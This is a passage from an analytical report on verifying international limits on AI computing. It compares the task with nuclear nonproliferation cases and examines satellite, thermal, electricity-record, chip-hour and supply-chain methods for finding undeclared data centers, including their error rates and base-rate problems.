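A formula then turns the gap into a chance of detection:

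detection probability = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The 0.10 is a floor, on the reasoning that some chance of discovery always remains. (An earlier equation in the paper has the sign of the gap reversed, but this version matches the text.) Putting numbers into the formula shows how sharply it turns:

- At −30, the starting point, detection is almost certain, at more than 99.99 percent.
- At −10 it is about 98 percent.
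- At 0, when the two sides are level, it is 55 percent.
- At +10 it is about 12 percent.

Allison and Herzog assume that states together start 0.05 secret weapons programs a year, or one every twenty years. They multiply this rate by the chance of escaping detection and add up the results over ten years to get the expected number of undetected programs, R. The probability of at least one undetected program is then 1 − e^(−R).

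They run the model with three speeds of technological progress on the hiding side. They also compare ordinary improvements in detection, worth 5 and 4 points, with a "moonshot" of three large upgrades worth 12, 10 and 10. In some runs, more states try to hide a site when the hiding side has a big enough lead, and the rate of attempts rises to as much as four times its starting value. The table gives the probability of at least one undetected attempt in ten years.

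| Doubling time on the hiding side | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot | Ordinary upgrades, more states tempted | Moonshot, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Based on these results, Allison and Herzog argue for investing early in detection. But if methods of hiding improve very fast, they argue, governments would gain more by controlling the technology or reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

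The argument for acting early is sensible, but the percentages depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. Allison and Herzog chose the steepness of the formula to match an IAEA goal of about 90 percent detection for significant diversions of nuclear material. That goal is for detecting missing material, and it does not show that 90 percent of hidden enrichment plants are found. The model's starting values also make detection today almost certain, which is higher than the IAEA goal.

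Allison and Herzog estimate 0.05 secret attempts a year by giving about ten technically capable states an annual chance of 0.5 percent each. They check this against four secret efforts discovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Leaving out Iraq and North Korea, whose programs began earlier, gives two in 34 years, or about 0.06 a year. This check has a survivorship problem because it counts only attempts that were discovered. If half of all attempts had escaped notice, the true rate would be twice as high.

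One of the sensitivity results also looks wrong. Allison and Herzog say that raising the detection floor from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. This change would, by their formula, lower the maximum chance of escaping detection from 90 to 85 percent, which cuts the risk by about 6 percent.

The moonshot fails in the fastest scenario largely because of the limits they chose. The hiding side can reach a score of 120, while the three upgrades take the searchers only to 82. If the hiding side's limit were 80, the searchers would lead again after the last upgrade in year six, however fast the hiding side had improved.

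## Can satellites find and measure an undeclared data center?

Satellite pictures can show that a large building is an AI data center and roughly how much power its computers could draw, if an analyst already knows which county or business park to look at. Finding one without such a lead is harder, and there is little public evidence on it.

Much of what is known comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of large AI data centers. The sites are lawful, and the companies have announced many of them, so Epoch's analysts often know roughly where to look, as ISIS did at Natanz after the NCRI had named the nearest village.

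### From a lead to a building

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that usually begins with written leads from company announcements, news reports, social media posts, other organizations' databases and an earlier list of computing clusters. For example, the researchers learned from the New York Times about Amazon data centers in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, they searched Google Earth images of the county and saw a large patch of freshly cleared land. Zooming in, they found buildings that could be data centers and that matched those at an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

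If searching the pictures fails, they go back to text and look for a document with a precise address, such as a building permit.

Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- Cooling equipment stands around the building or on its roof, usually as rectangular units with fans on top.
- Backup generators, mostly diesel, sit in a row along the side of the building.
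- A substation nearby connects the site to the grid. In the United States it usually looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that such features are recognizable when each pixel covers 50 centimeters of ground or less. For the small fans on some chillers, each pixel must cover less than 30 centimeters. An equally large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

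These are guidelines, and many sites depart from them. Substations in China are often indoors, as are some in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet according to Epoch AI it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as builders pack more power into each building. For now, the absence of visible fans does not rule out an AI data center, just as the absence of visible cooling equipment did not rule out a reactor at Al Kibar.

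The analysts sometimes find a site they were not looking for. While searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of Meta's Prometheus data center, they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft, though a lead had brought them to the park. An academic study, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), also started from existing information, in this case vendors' records and addresses. It then used satellite and aerial pictures to check that each address fell on a building that could reasonably be a data center. According to the study, the pictures can be out of date, so the newest buildings may be missing.

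Without a lead, an analyst would have to search the whole country. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial satellite pictures at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so covering a country of a million square kilometers once would cost about $15 million at the lowest price. A cheaper approach would start with Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, whose pictures are free and frequent. These pictures are too coarse to show fans, but they do show cleared land and new buildings, and the analyst could then buy sharper pictures of only those places. A government with its own satellites wouldn't pay these prices, but it would still have to decide which of a country's many new buildings to examine more closely.

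It would also have to decide quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt (1,000 MW) of total power, although some of the completion dates were forecasts. Identifying Fordow took about three years.

### What does 45 percent coverage mean?

The database opened in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. Epoch AI estimated that these sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that customers had received by then, a share it put at about 15 percent. For November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 45 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 78 percent. It now lists 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power.

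The interval means that the database could be missing anywhere from 22 to 70 percent of the world's AI computing. Still, nobody can estimate even roughly what share of secret enrichment plants is missing from the public record, because their total is unknown, whereas the total for AI computing can be estimated from chip sales.

The 45 percent figure is not an estimate of the chance of finding a hidden data center. The researchers left many sites out on purpose, since they prioritized the largest, concentrated on the United States, and mostly excluded sites that began operating before 2024. Much of the missing computing is probably in ordinary data centers that they have not yet added. But few owners of the sites in the database were trying to keep them out of it, so the share could be far lower among sites that a government kept secret.

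Even a database with very high coverage could miss a serious violation. In late 2025, 100,000 H100-equivalents were less than 1 percent of the world total, so a database could include 99 percent of all AI computing and still lack a site of that size.

### Counting fans in Omaha

Once analysts have located a data center, they can estimate its power from its cooling equipment, which has to be big enough to remove the heat the computers give off. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, calls cooling "a very useful clue" in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, because there is often little other information about power.

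Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to model how much heat a unit can remove given its type, floor space, and the number and size of its fans. A picture of one building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.

A permit document allows a check. It gives the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. Engineers conventionally allow 3 gallons a minute for each "cooling tower ton", a unit of heat removal equal to 4,396 watts. So:

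- 144,480 gallons a minute ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons
- 48,160 tons × 4,396 watts = about 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1 percent.

Cooling capacity is slightly more than IT power, because power supplies and lighting also give off heat, but less than the facility's total power. The researchers assume that for a company like Google, total power at peak is 1.2 times IT power. The computers in this building could therefore draw about 175 to 210 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the whole Omaha site has 237 MW of IT power.

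The Omaha result may be unusually good. Epoch AI says it has a true figure for cooling capacity in only two cases, presumably including Omaha, and that its estimates were nearly perfect in both. In other cases it compared the model with less direct evidence, such as the power that a known number of chips would need, and the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of those reference values. Judging by product specifications alone, the error could be as much as a factor of two in either direction.

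Overall, the researchers think an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is 71 to 140 MW. The error range may be too narrow, because the researchers adjusted the model after comparing it with the reference data. It would be fairer to test the model on sites that weren't used to adjust it.

The larger danger is misidentifying the equipment. When the researchers applied their cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. They later learned that the supposed towers were air-cooled condensers. An error that large is easy to catch, but the same confusion might have gone unnoticed if it had turned 60 MW into 100 MW.

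Other sources help catch such errors. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the researchers had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. Some of the estimates came from direct reports of the site's capacity. Someone assessing an undeclared site would probably have no company statements or permits, and might have to rely on the cooling equipment alone.

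### From megawatts to chips

An agreement on AI would probably limit computing power, which can be estimated only roughly from a picture of fans. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a building contains, it infers them from the owner and the opening date. For example, it assumes that a data center Google opened in early 2026 contains a mix of two recent generations of Google's own chips. This method might not work for an undeclared site, because the owner might be unknown and the chips might be older than the building.

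How much computing a site gets from its power depends heavily on the type of chip. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power in Epoch AI's database, at 1,037 MW. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, has 946 MW but about 36 percent more computing (1,112,000 H100-equivalents against 818,000). Epoch AI expects IT power at Omaha to rise by two-thirds and computing to more than quadruple by the third quarter of 2028, so an analyst who counted only cooling towers would miss most of the increase in computing.

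More efficient chips also make a given amount of computing harder for satellites to detect, because it needs less power. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. If that continues, the computing that takes 130 MW with 100,000 H100s would take about 32 MW with chips three years newer and about 12 MW with chips five years newer. A fixed limit on computing would therefore become harder to enforce by satellite each year.

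Some researchers have doubted that satellites are much use for this. In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are difficult to determine from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that satellites can't see chips indoors, but argues that the images are valuable for checking construction and broadly estimating capacity. Its case studies of a site in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis found inconsistencies between what companies had announced and what was visible on the ground.

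This suggests that satellites may be more useful for checking declarations than for finding undeclared sites. Suppose a state reports a 50 MW data center, but satellite images show enough cooling for 200 MW. Even if that estimate were too high by a factor of two, the site would have enough cooling for 100 MW, and the state would have to explain the difference.

### What happens below 10 megawatts?

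In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that sorts satellite pictures by whether they show a data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the four was a small university cluster.

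The paper does not give the number of sites above 10 MW, so it is hard to judge how much the perfect score means. If there were only ten, a program that recognizes three-quarters of such sites on average would still find all ten about 6 percent of the time. If there were 100, a perfect score would be much stronger evidence. The paper also omits how many other buildings the program mistook for data centers, which matters just as much when searching a whole country.

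The four misses are weak evidence too. A program that recognizes 40 percent of small sites would miss four in a row about 13 percent of the time. The sample apparently contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so we can't tell from it where in that range the program starts to fail. The 5,000-chip sites that Scher and Thiergart worry about, at 6.5 MW each, are in that range.

Cooling equipment is the better reason to draw the line near 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A building of 2,000 square meters can hold 10,000 H100-equivalents, but a group of cooling towers beside a building that small would look odd. Data centers that use less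 power tend to have cooling equipment that many ordinary buildings also have.

However, 10 MW is not a general detection limit. Koopmanschap and Barten say that their figure rests on a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research does not reflect. The figure could also be too optimistic, because it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They do not think searchers could rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect the largest of these to be difficult to conceal.

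Analysts can also recognize and measure data centers much smaller than those they can count on finding. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* estimates that the site has 16 MW of IT power and 20,000 H100-equivalents, and reports details as fine as 17 cooling units on the roof of an unfinished building. The researchers had permits and public disclosures as well as pictures. Yet Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many sites below 100 MW, because some are so obscure that no news story, rumor or database mentions them.

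### Is it switched on?

An ordinary picture shows that cooling equipment is installed, but often not whether it is running. Thermal cameras, which record heat, can help. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a construction-monitoring company's drone survey of a data center at Vineland. One 50 MW unit had a reported startup date of October 2025, and cooling equipment covered its roof, but thermal images showed that the roof was uniformly cold. SynMax concluded that the unit was not yet running, because a working data center of that size would give off heat clearly visible in the images.

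An analyst with only ordinary pictures might have counted those 50 MW as running. However, this is the company's account of its own product, and a cold roof shows only that the equipment was not giving off heat when the drone flew over.

A government with something to hide can also refuse drones access to its airspace, which satellites do not need. SatVu, a company that sells thermal satellite images, says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that its images, with 3.5-meter pixels, can show a data center starting up, often days or weeks before any public announcement. The article gives no error rate. SatVu also promises monitoring "regardless of weather", but Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser note in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) that cloud often limits conventional thermal satellites.

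Heat should be more useful for data centers than it was for centrifuge plants, which use far less power. Thermal images could show, under an agreement, that a site a state had declared closed was running again, or that a new one had started before its declared date. They are less useful for showing what a building is for. SatVu's own example is a site in Rockdale, Texas, where the computers mine bitcoin.

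A working data center does not necessarily run at full power. Epoch AI says that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Cooling equipment therefore indicates how much power a site could use, and a thermal image indicates that the site is operating.

### Under the sea and under the ground

Engineers have put small data centers on the seabed, where cold water carries away the heat. Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could secretly break an agreement by putting 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw 150 to 200 MW, on the seabed. They estimate that this would take 75 to 100 sealed pods. Existing projects are much smaller. A Chinese one near Shanghai, which is only partly underwater, was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

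They think a wealthy state could supply enough power and cooling, but repairs would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. On land, a technician can often clean or reconnect a faulty cable, but in today's underwater designs the whole pod has to be raised to replace a failed part.

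Once such a site was running, ordinary satellite cameras and radar could not detect it directly, and its heat would usually be too spread out to notice at the surface. Underwater microphones might pick up its hum, but only from fairly close by, and the hum would resemble that of other electrical equipment at sea.

Teague and colleagues think that outsiders would have a much better chance of finding the site during construction. Relatively few shipyards can build large pressure-resistant hulls. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables required. Satellites can watch the yards and track the ships. After construction, frequent repairs would probably bring ships back to the same spot. But if the work was finished before monitoring began, the best opportunity to find the site would have passed, as it had at Al Kibar.

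They consider an underwater site a less likely way to cheat than an underground site or one that looks like an ordinary industrial building. Both alternatives would be easier to build discreetly and to maintain, though perhaps easier to detect once running. This ranking is more an informed judgment than a finding, because they studied only underwater sites in detail.

Construction may also be the easiest part of an underground site to notice, but Scher and Thiergart warn that methods for detecting it may not be able to tell a data center from other underground projects. Intelligence agencies had the same problem at Fordow.

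A buried data center would have to get rid of far more heat than Fordow did, so its cooling equipment would be harder to overlook. If Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges each used as much power as a Pakistani-type P-2 machine, together they would draw about 600 kilowatts, while 10,000 H100s draw more than 20 times as much.

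## What if the data center looks like an ordinary business?

In the IAEA's view, Iran broke its obligations by building Fordow without reporting it, regardless of what it planned to do with the uranium. Identifying the plant was therefore enough to establish a violation. But AI data centers are legal, and many companies own or rent them. Even if states agreed to limit AI development, they would probably restrict only certain uses of computing. A searcher who identified an AI data center would still have to find out who was using it and for what.

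States could narrow this difference by agreeing to list every AI data center above a certain size. An unlisted site would then be a violation in itself, as an unlisted enrichment plant is. But a state could also break the agreement inside a data center that everyone knew about. Commercial cover can take three forms:

- **Disguised building:** the data center looks like a warehouse or factory, much as Syria's reactor looked like a plain box.
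- **Secret user:** the data center operates openly as a business, but one of its customers is hiding behind it.
- **Undeclared work:** the state has declared the data center, but some of its chips do work that the state has not reported.

Satellites can help only with the disguised building, because in the other two cases the searcher already knows where the data center is. Teague and colleagues think a disguised building would be even easier to set up than an underground site, because its deliveries and staff would attract little attention.

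### From 10,000 chips to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten asked how distinctive a data center still looks as it gets smaller. They compared the cooling equipment that data centers of three sizes would need with the equipment American commercial buildings already have.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How common it is in US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers: 3% of buildings up to 18,500 square meters, 43% of larger ones |
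| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, 19% of floor space |
| 100 | 100 kW | Small air-conditioning units | Packaged units: 43% of buildings, 58% of floor space |

A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents would stand out because of its cooling towers. One with 1,000 would more likely use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that also sit on or beside hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a 12-meter container, and the cooling units outside look like those of any other small business.

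These figures are stronger evidence for the last step than for the one before it. Central chillers are found in 3 percent of all commercial buildings, the same share as cooling towers among the smaller ones. Buildings with central chillers have 19 percent of the floor space, so on average they are about six times the size of the average commercial building. A chiller on a very small building might still look odd. But the United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, and 3 percent of them is more than 170,000, far too many to visit. The building survey dates from 2018 and covers only the United States.

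A hundred H100s are far too few to train a leading AI model today, but small sites still matter because a state could link many of them together and because training methods are improving. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that these methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later and about 100 a little over four years later. Nobody knows whether the rate will hold, but some proposals already allow for it. The strictest of those that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would require monitoring from 16 H100s upward.

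The conclusion that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out is a judgment. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that researchers have barely investigated what deliberate concealment can achieve, and they considered only technical limits. Commercial secrecy or a government's refusal to cooperate might stop a search before it reaches those limits.

They think finding hidden sites is the part of an agreement most likely to fail as the limit on computing gets lower. If states could track every new chip into a monitored data center, searchers would need to look for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began.

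### Reading the electricity meter

Making a data center look like a warehouse does not reduce the electricity its computers use. An analyst with a utility's records could look for customers whose use is high and nearly constant. Most commercial buildings use much more power during the day than at night, while computers in a data center can run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten say a utility would notice a constant load of 10 MW.

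A high, flat load is a reason to look at a building more closely, but it would not by itself show what the customer was doing. Aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously, and large hospitals and university campuses use a lot of power at night. At 1 MW, the candidates also include cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges.

Cryptocurrency mines are especially easy to confuse with AI data centers, because they too are buildings full of computers. *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), from the U.S. Energy Information Administration, counts 137 American mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each. After allowing for cooling and other overheads, 75 MW would run roughly 38,000 to 52,000 H100s.

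Hourly electricity records might distinguish some cryptocurrency mines from other users. Majumder and Aravena (2024), in *An Econometric Analysis of Large Flexible Cryptocurrency-mining Consumers in Electricity Markets*, studied mines in Texas, where a single firm can draw as much as 700 MW. They found that the mines' short-term consumption depended mainly on temperature and electricity prices, and was not directly correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. *High Resolution Modeling and Analysis of Cryptocurrency Mining's Impact on Power Grids* (2022), which also used Texas data, reports that in some hours mining fell as demand on the grid rose, with a correlation of −0.76, compared with +0.97 for other users. But other figures in the same study put the correlation for mining close to zero, so the pattern does not always appear. An analyst could perhaps set aside a mine that shuts down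 whenever power is expensive, but would still have to suspect one that runs constantly.

The EIA's experience suggests that the method is hard to use even in the United States. Its estimate of mining's share of American electricity ran from 0.6 to 2.3 percent. One difficulty it named, as quoted by Industrial Info, was identifying miners "among millions of U.S. end-use customers". According to a Reuters report by Kearney, the EIA began an emergency survey in 2024 but dropped it after two mining companies sued, calling it rushed and invasive. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still listed better tracking of existing mines as something the government could do, so the government has probably not replaced the count of 137.

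These mines were lawful businesses, and most had no particular reason to hide from a statistics agency. A police force or an intelligence service would have stronger tools than the EIA had. But a foreign government would need records from utilities in the country it suspected, and that country's government could withhold or alter them. Electricity monitoring therefore seems better suited to a government checking its own companies than to one checking a rival.

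Even a cooperative utility knows only about the power it supplies. The Institute for Energy Research's *Despite Hype, the Top 10 Data Center States Averaged 14.46¢ Per Kwh* cites a count of at least 46 data centers that use their own power plants, with a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts. That total presumably includes unbuilt capacity, since the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined IT power of only 15.1 gigawatts. Still, as more lawful data centers generate their own electricity, a site that hardly appears in a utility's records will look less unusual. Its power plant would, however, be another feature to look for in satellite images.

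### How many data centers are there to check?

The usual estimate, from *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), is that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, with 70 percent confidence. Koopmanschap and Barten say this was probably an undercount even then, because it missed some Chinese sites and some that companies run for themselves. Builders have since added many more.

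Their count of sites above 100 MW shows how rough such estimates are. They added up 67 large sites reported by American companies, assumed that China had about half as many, and arrived at roughly 100. As a check, they started from the roughly 45,000 MW of electricity that all data centers used. If large sites used at most half of that and averaged 100 MW each, there would be at most 225. The two methods agree to within about a factor of two, which is reasonable for a rough estimate but leaves room for many unlisted sites.

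Newer counts are larger but measure something different. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* counts 1,360 large data centers run by "hyperscale" companies, the biggest cloud and internet firms, at the end of 2025. ABI Research (2026) forecasts 3,207 hyperscale sites for 2026. The two firms are probably using different definitions, since counting errors are unlikely to explain a gap of almost 2,000 sites. Neither figure is a count of all data centers above 10 MW.

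The United States may soon have a better list of data centers. In March 2026 the EIA announced pilot surveys of 196 companies in three regions (EIA 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) complained that taking part was voluntary and that each company had to describe only one of its data centers. On November 27 the agency proposed an annual survey of every data center of 1 MW or more and expects about 1,400 filers, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The survey could begin in 2027.

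A 1 MW survey threshold would cover sites with as few as 500 to 700 H100s. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), says that the US federal energy regulator has approved a separate requirement for utilities to register customers that use 50 MW or more. A data center would need roughly 25,000 to 35,000 H100s to reach that level.

The owner of a hidden data center would be unlikely to fill in the EIA's survey. But a good list of lawful data centers would let analysts concentrate on the buildings they couldn't explain. The EIA wants the survey for energy statistics, and other countries would have to collect similar information before it could be used to check an international agreement.

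### Whose computers are they?

A secret user could rent computing from a data center that is on every list. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much of it each user has. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from Oracle, Amazon and others, and the arrangement for a particular building is often secret. These are ordinary business deals, so secrecy about a customer is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

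The owner's name may not help much in identifying who uses a data center. One company may own the building, another may run the computers and a third may use them. Synergy reports that hyperscale companies lease over 40 percent of their capacity from someone else. In a colocation center, many customers keep their own servers under one roof, so someone looking from outside sees the cooling equipment for all of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* cites an estimate that colocation and hyperscale centers together held 74 percent of computer servers in 2023.

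At Natanz, Iran used a front company to buy equipment, and each purchase was a possible lead. A front company that rented computing power might never buy a chip, but its landlord or cloud provider would have a contract and payment records. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would require providers to verify who their customers are. Those checks could catch a foreign user or a private company. They would be much less useful if the provider's own government were the secret user, because that government could tell the provider what to record.

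Visiting every data center would be expensive and often pointless. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that AI used less than a fifth of data centers' electricity. The share has probably risen since, but inspectors would still visit many buildings with no AI chips. Some data centers run classified government networks, and few governments would let foreign inspectors into them. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors who got in would have to find out whether the building held AI chips and what the chips were doing. They therefore prefer tracking chips to tracking buildings, though they think an agreement should do both.

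### Undeclared work at a declared site

If a state has declared a data center, inspectors can count its chips and try to account for the time each one spends working. One chip running for one hour is a chip-hour. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which the operator logs its work, inspectors check the log, and the operator shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

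Suppose a site has 10,000 chips:

- In a 30-day month it has 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours.
- The operator can account for 6.5 million.
- The missing 700,000 would keep about 970 chips busy all month.

Whether that gap matters depends on the agreement. A gap of 10 percent in the log would not be surprising even if the operator were hiding nothing, because some equipment in a working data center is usually idle. A power meter on the servers could help show whether the chips were idle.

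The log itself might be false. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the reported work on computers that both sides trust to see whether the results match. Baker and colleagues also describe devices that would record the data passing between chips or the power the chips use. But they warn that an operator could probably get around such devices until researchers have done much more work on them. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell what chips are doing from their power use alone if the operator is trying to mislead inspectors.

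The IAEA's accounts of nuclear material work in a similar way, but uranium missing from the accounts still exists somewhere, and inspectors may find it or traces of it years later, as they did in Syria. A missing chip-hour is gone once the month is over. The trained model would survive, but it is a computer file that takes up little physical space and that someone can copy to another place.

### One guilty site in 1,000

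Lawful data centers are so common that most of the sites flagged by even a good test will be innocent. Suppose a country has 1,000 candidate sites, and one of them is secretly breaking an agreement. Suppose also that a test based on satellite images and electricity records catches 90 percent of violators but wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent sites, or about 50 of them. These rates are invented, since nobody has published real ones for such a search.

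- Innocent sites flagged: 999 × 5% = about 50
- Guilty sites flagged, on average: 1 × 90% = 0.9
- Chance that a flagged site is the guilty one: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 50) = about 1.8%

The test is still useful because it raises the chance that a flagged site is a hidden AI data center from 0.1 percent to 1.8 percent. But anyone who accused the owner on this evidence would almost certainly be wrong.

Even if the test caught every violator, the chance that a flagged site is guilty would rise only to about 2 percent. Lowering the false positive rate would help much more. At 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent, the test would flag about five innocent sites, and the chance would be 15 percent. The problem is worse for smaller sites because there are more innocent candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers above 1 MW worldwide. With one guilty site among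 30,000 and the original error rates, the test would flag about 1,500 innocent sites, and a flagged site would have a 0.06 percent chance of being guilty.

Another kind of evidence can raise the chance much faster. Suppose an investigator finds evidence about a flagged site that turns up for 40 percent of hidden AI data centers and 2 percent of other sites, making it 20 times as likely if the site is a hidden data center. Odds of 0.9 to 50 that the site is one would become 18 to 50, a chance of about 26 percent. A second, equally strong and independent piece of evidence would raise the chance to about 88 percent.

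Combining clues works only if they are independent. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, which is reasonable when searching for a disguised building, since it may look ordinary but still use an unusual amount of power. But once the searcher knows that the building is full of computers, the two methods give largely the same information. Lawful data centers and bitcoin mines also have high power use and a lot of cooling equipment, so multiplying the two clues would make an innocent site look far more suspicious than it should. Evidence about the user, such as a contract or an employee's account, would add more.

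How certain a searcher needs to be depends on what they plan to do about a suspected site. If an agreement gave inspectors the right to visit, they might be able to check 50 false positives. A government that meant to sabotage or bomb the site would need far better evidence, because with a 26 percent chance of being right, it would attack an innocent business about three times out of four.

Visiting every flagged site would also tell the inspectors something if they found nothing. Suppose they initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that the country had one guilty site. If they reliably cleared every flagged site, that chance would drop to about 9 percent. It would not reach zero, because the test misses one guilty site in ten. It would drop by less if inspectors could walk through a guilty data center without recognizing what its computers had been doing.

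## Can AI chips be traced as centrifuge parts were?

Searchers who can't recognize an illicit data center by its appearance can try tracing its equipment instead. British and American intelligence services traced centrifuge parts in the early 2000s, and what they learned helped to end Libya's nuclear weapons program. AI chips should be easier to trace because very few companies can make them and they are hard to mistake for anything else. However, companies lawfully buy millions of them, and public figures show who owns most of them but not where they are. The chips that nobody can locate far outnumber those a violator would need.

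### Suppliers lead to buyers

A state can rarely make everything a nuclear weapons program needs, so Bowen and colleagues think that investigating purchases and payments can be very productive. Centrifuges require strong metal tubes, precisely machined small parts, vacuum pumps and specialized electrical equipment. A government that can't order these openly may use front companies or false end-use declarations, which misstate who will use the goods and for what. Each extra company makes the real buyer harder to identify, but it also creates another invoice, bank transfer or shipping record that someone might find.

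Suppliers often have several customers, so an investigator who identifies one supplier may find several secret programs. The best-known example is A. Q. Khan's network. In 1976 Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, where he built the plant that enriched uranium for the country's first nuclear test. He later used his purchasing contacts to sell the technology to customers including Iran and Libya. IAEA experts concluded that both countries' drawings of an advanced centrifuge had the same origin.

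### Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges

Libya approached Khan in 1997, according to a statement by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004). Much of the statement relies on the questioning of B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had sold air conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory and became one of his middlemen. Libya was buying a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges. *AQ Khan Redux*, from the British defense institute RUSI, estimates that the order required about a million parts.

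British intelligence picked up scattered clues about Khan's sales during the 1990s. By April 2000 its analysts had linked him to enrichment equipment for a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. By March 2002 they knew that he was running the business through associates in Dubai and had production facilities in Malaysia. British and American agencies learned this by identifying the network's main members and targeting their businesses for years. Official accounts give few details about the informants or intercepts that made this possible.

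The two governments delayed breaking up the network because they wanted to learn who else was buying. Meanwhile, Libya kept receiving deliveries. Tahir told the police that Khan had sent Libya uranium gas and centrifuges by air in about 2001 and 2002. By January 2003, British analysts were particularly worried about how much progress Libya might make.

The Malaysian factory, Scomi Precision Engineering, had about 30 permanent staff and made parts for vehicles and other machinery. Its employees thought Tahir's order was for the oil and gas industry. The factory bought 300 metric tons of aluminum from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, in grades not subject to export controls. Tahir had placed a consultant, Urs Tinner, at the factory. Tinner took back the drawings whenever a part was finished and deleted the copies on the factory's computer. Between December 2002 and August 2003,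 the factory sent four shipments to a trading company in Dubai. The police found papers documenting delivery as far as Dubai, but none that mentioned Libya.

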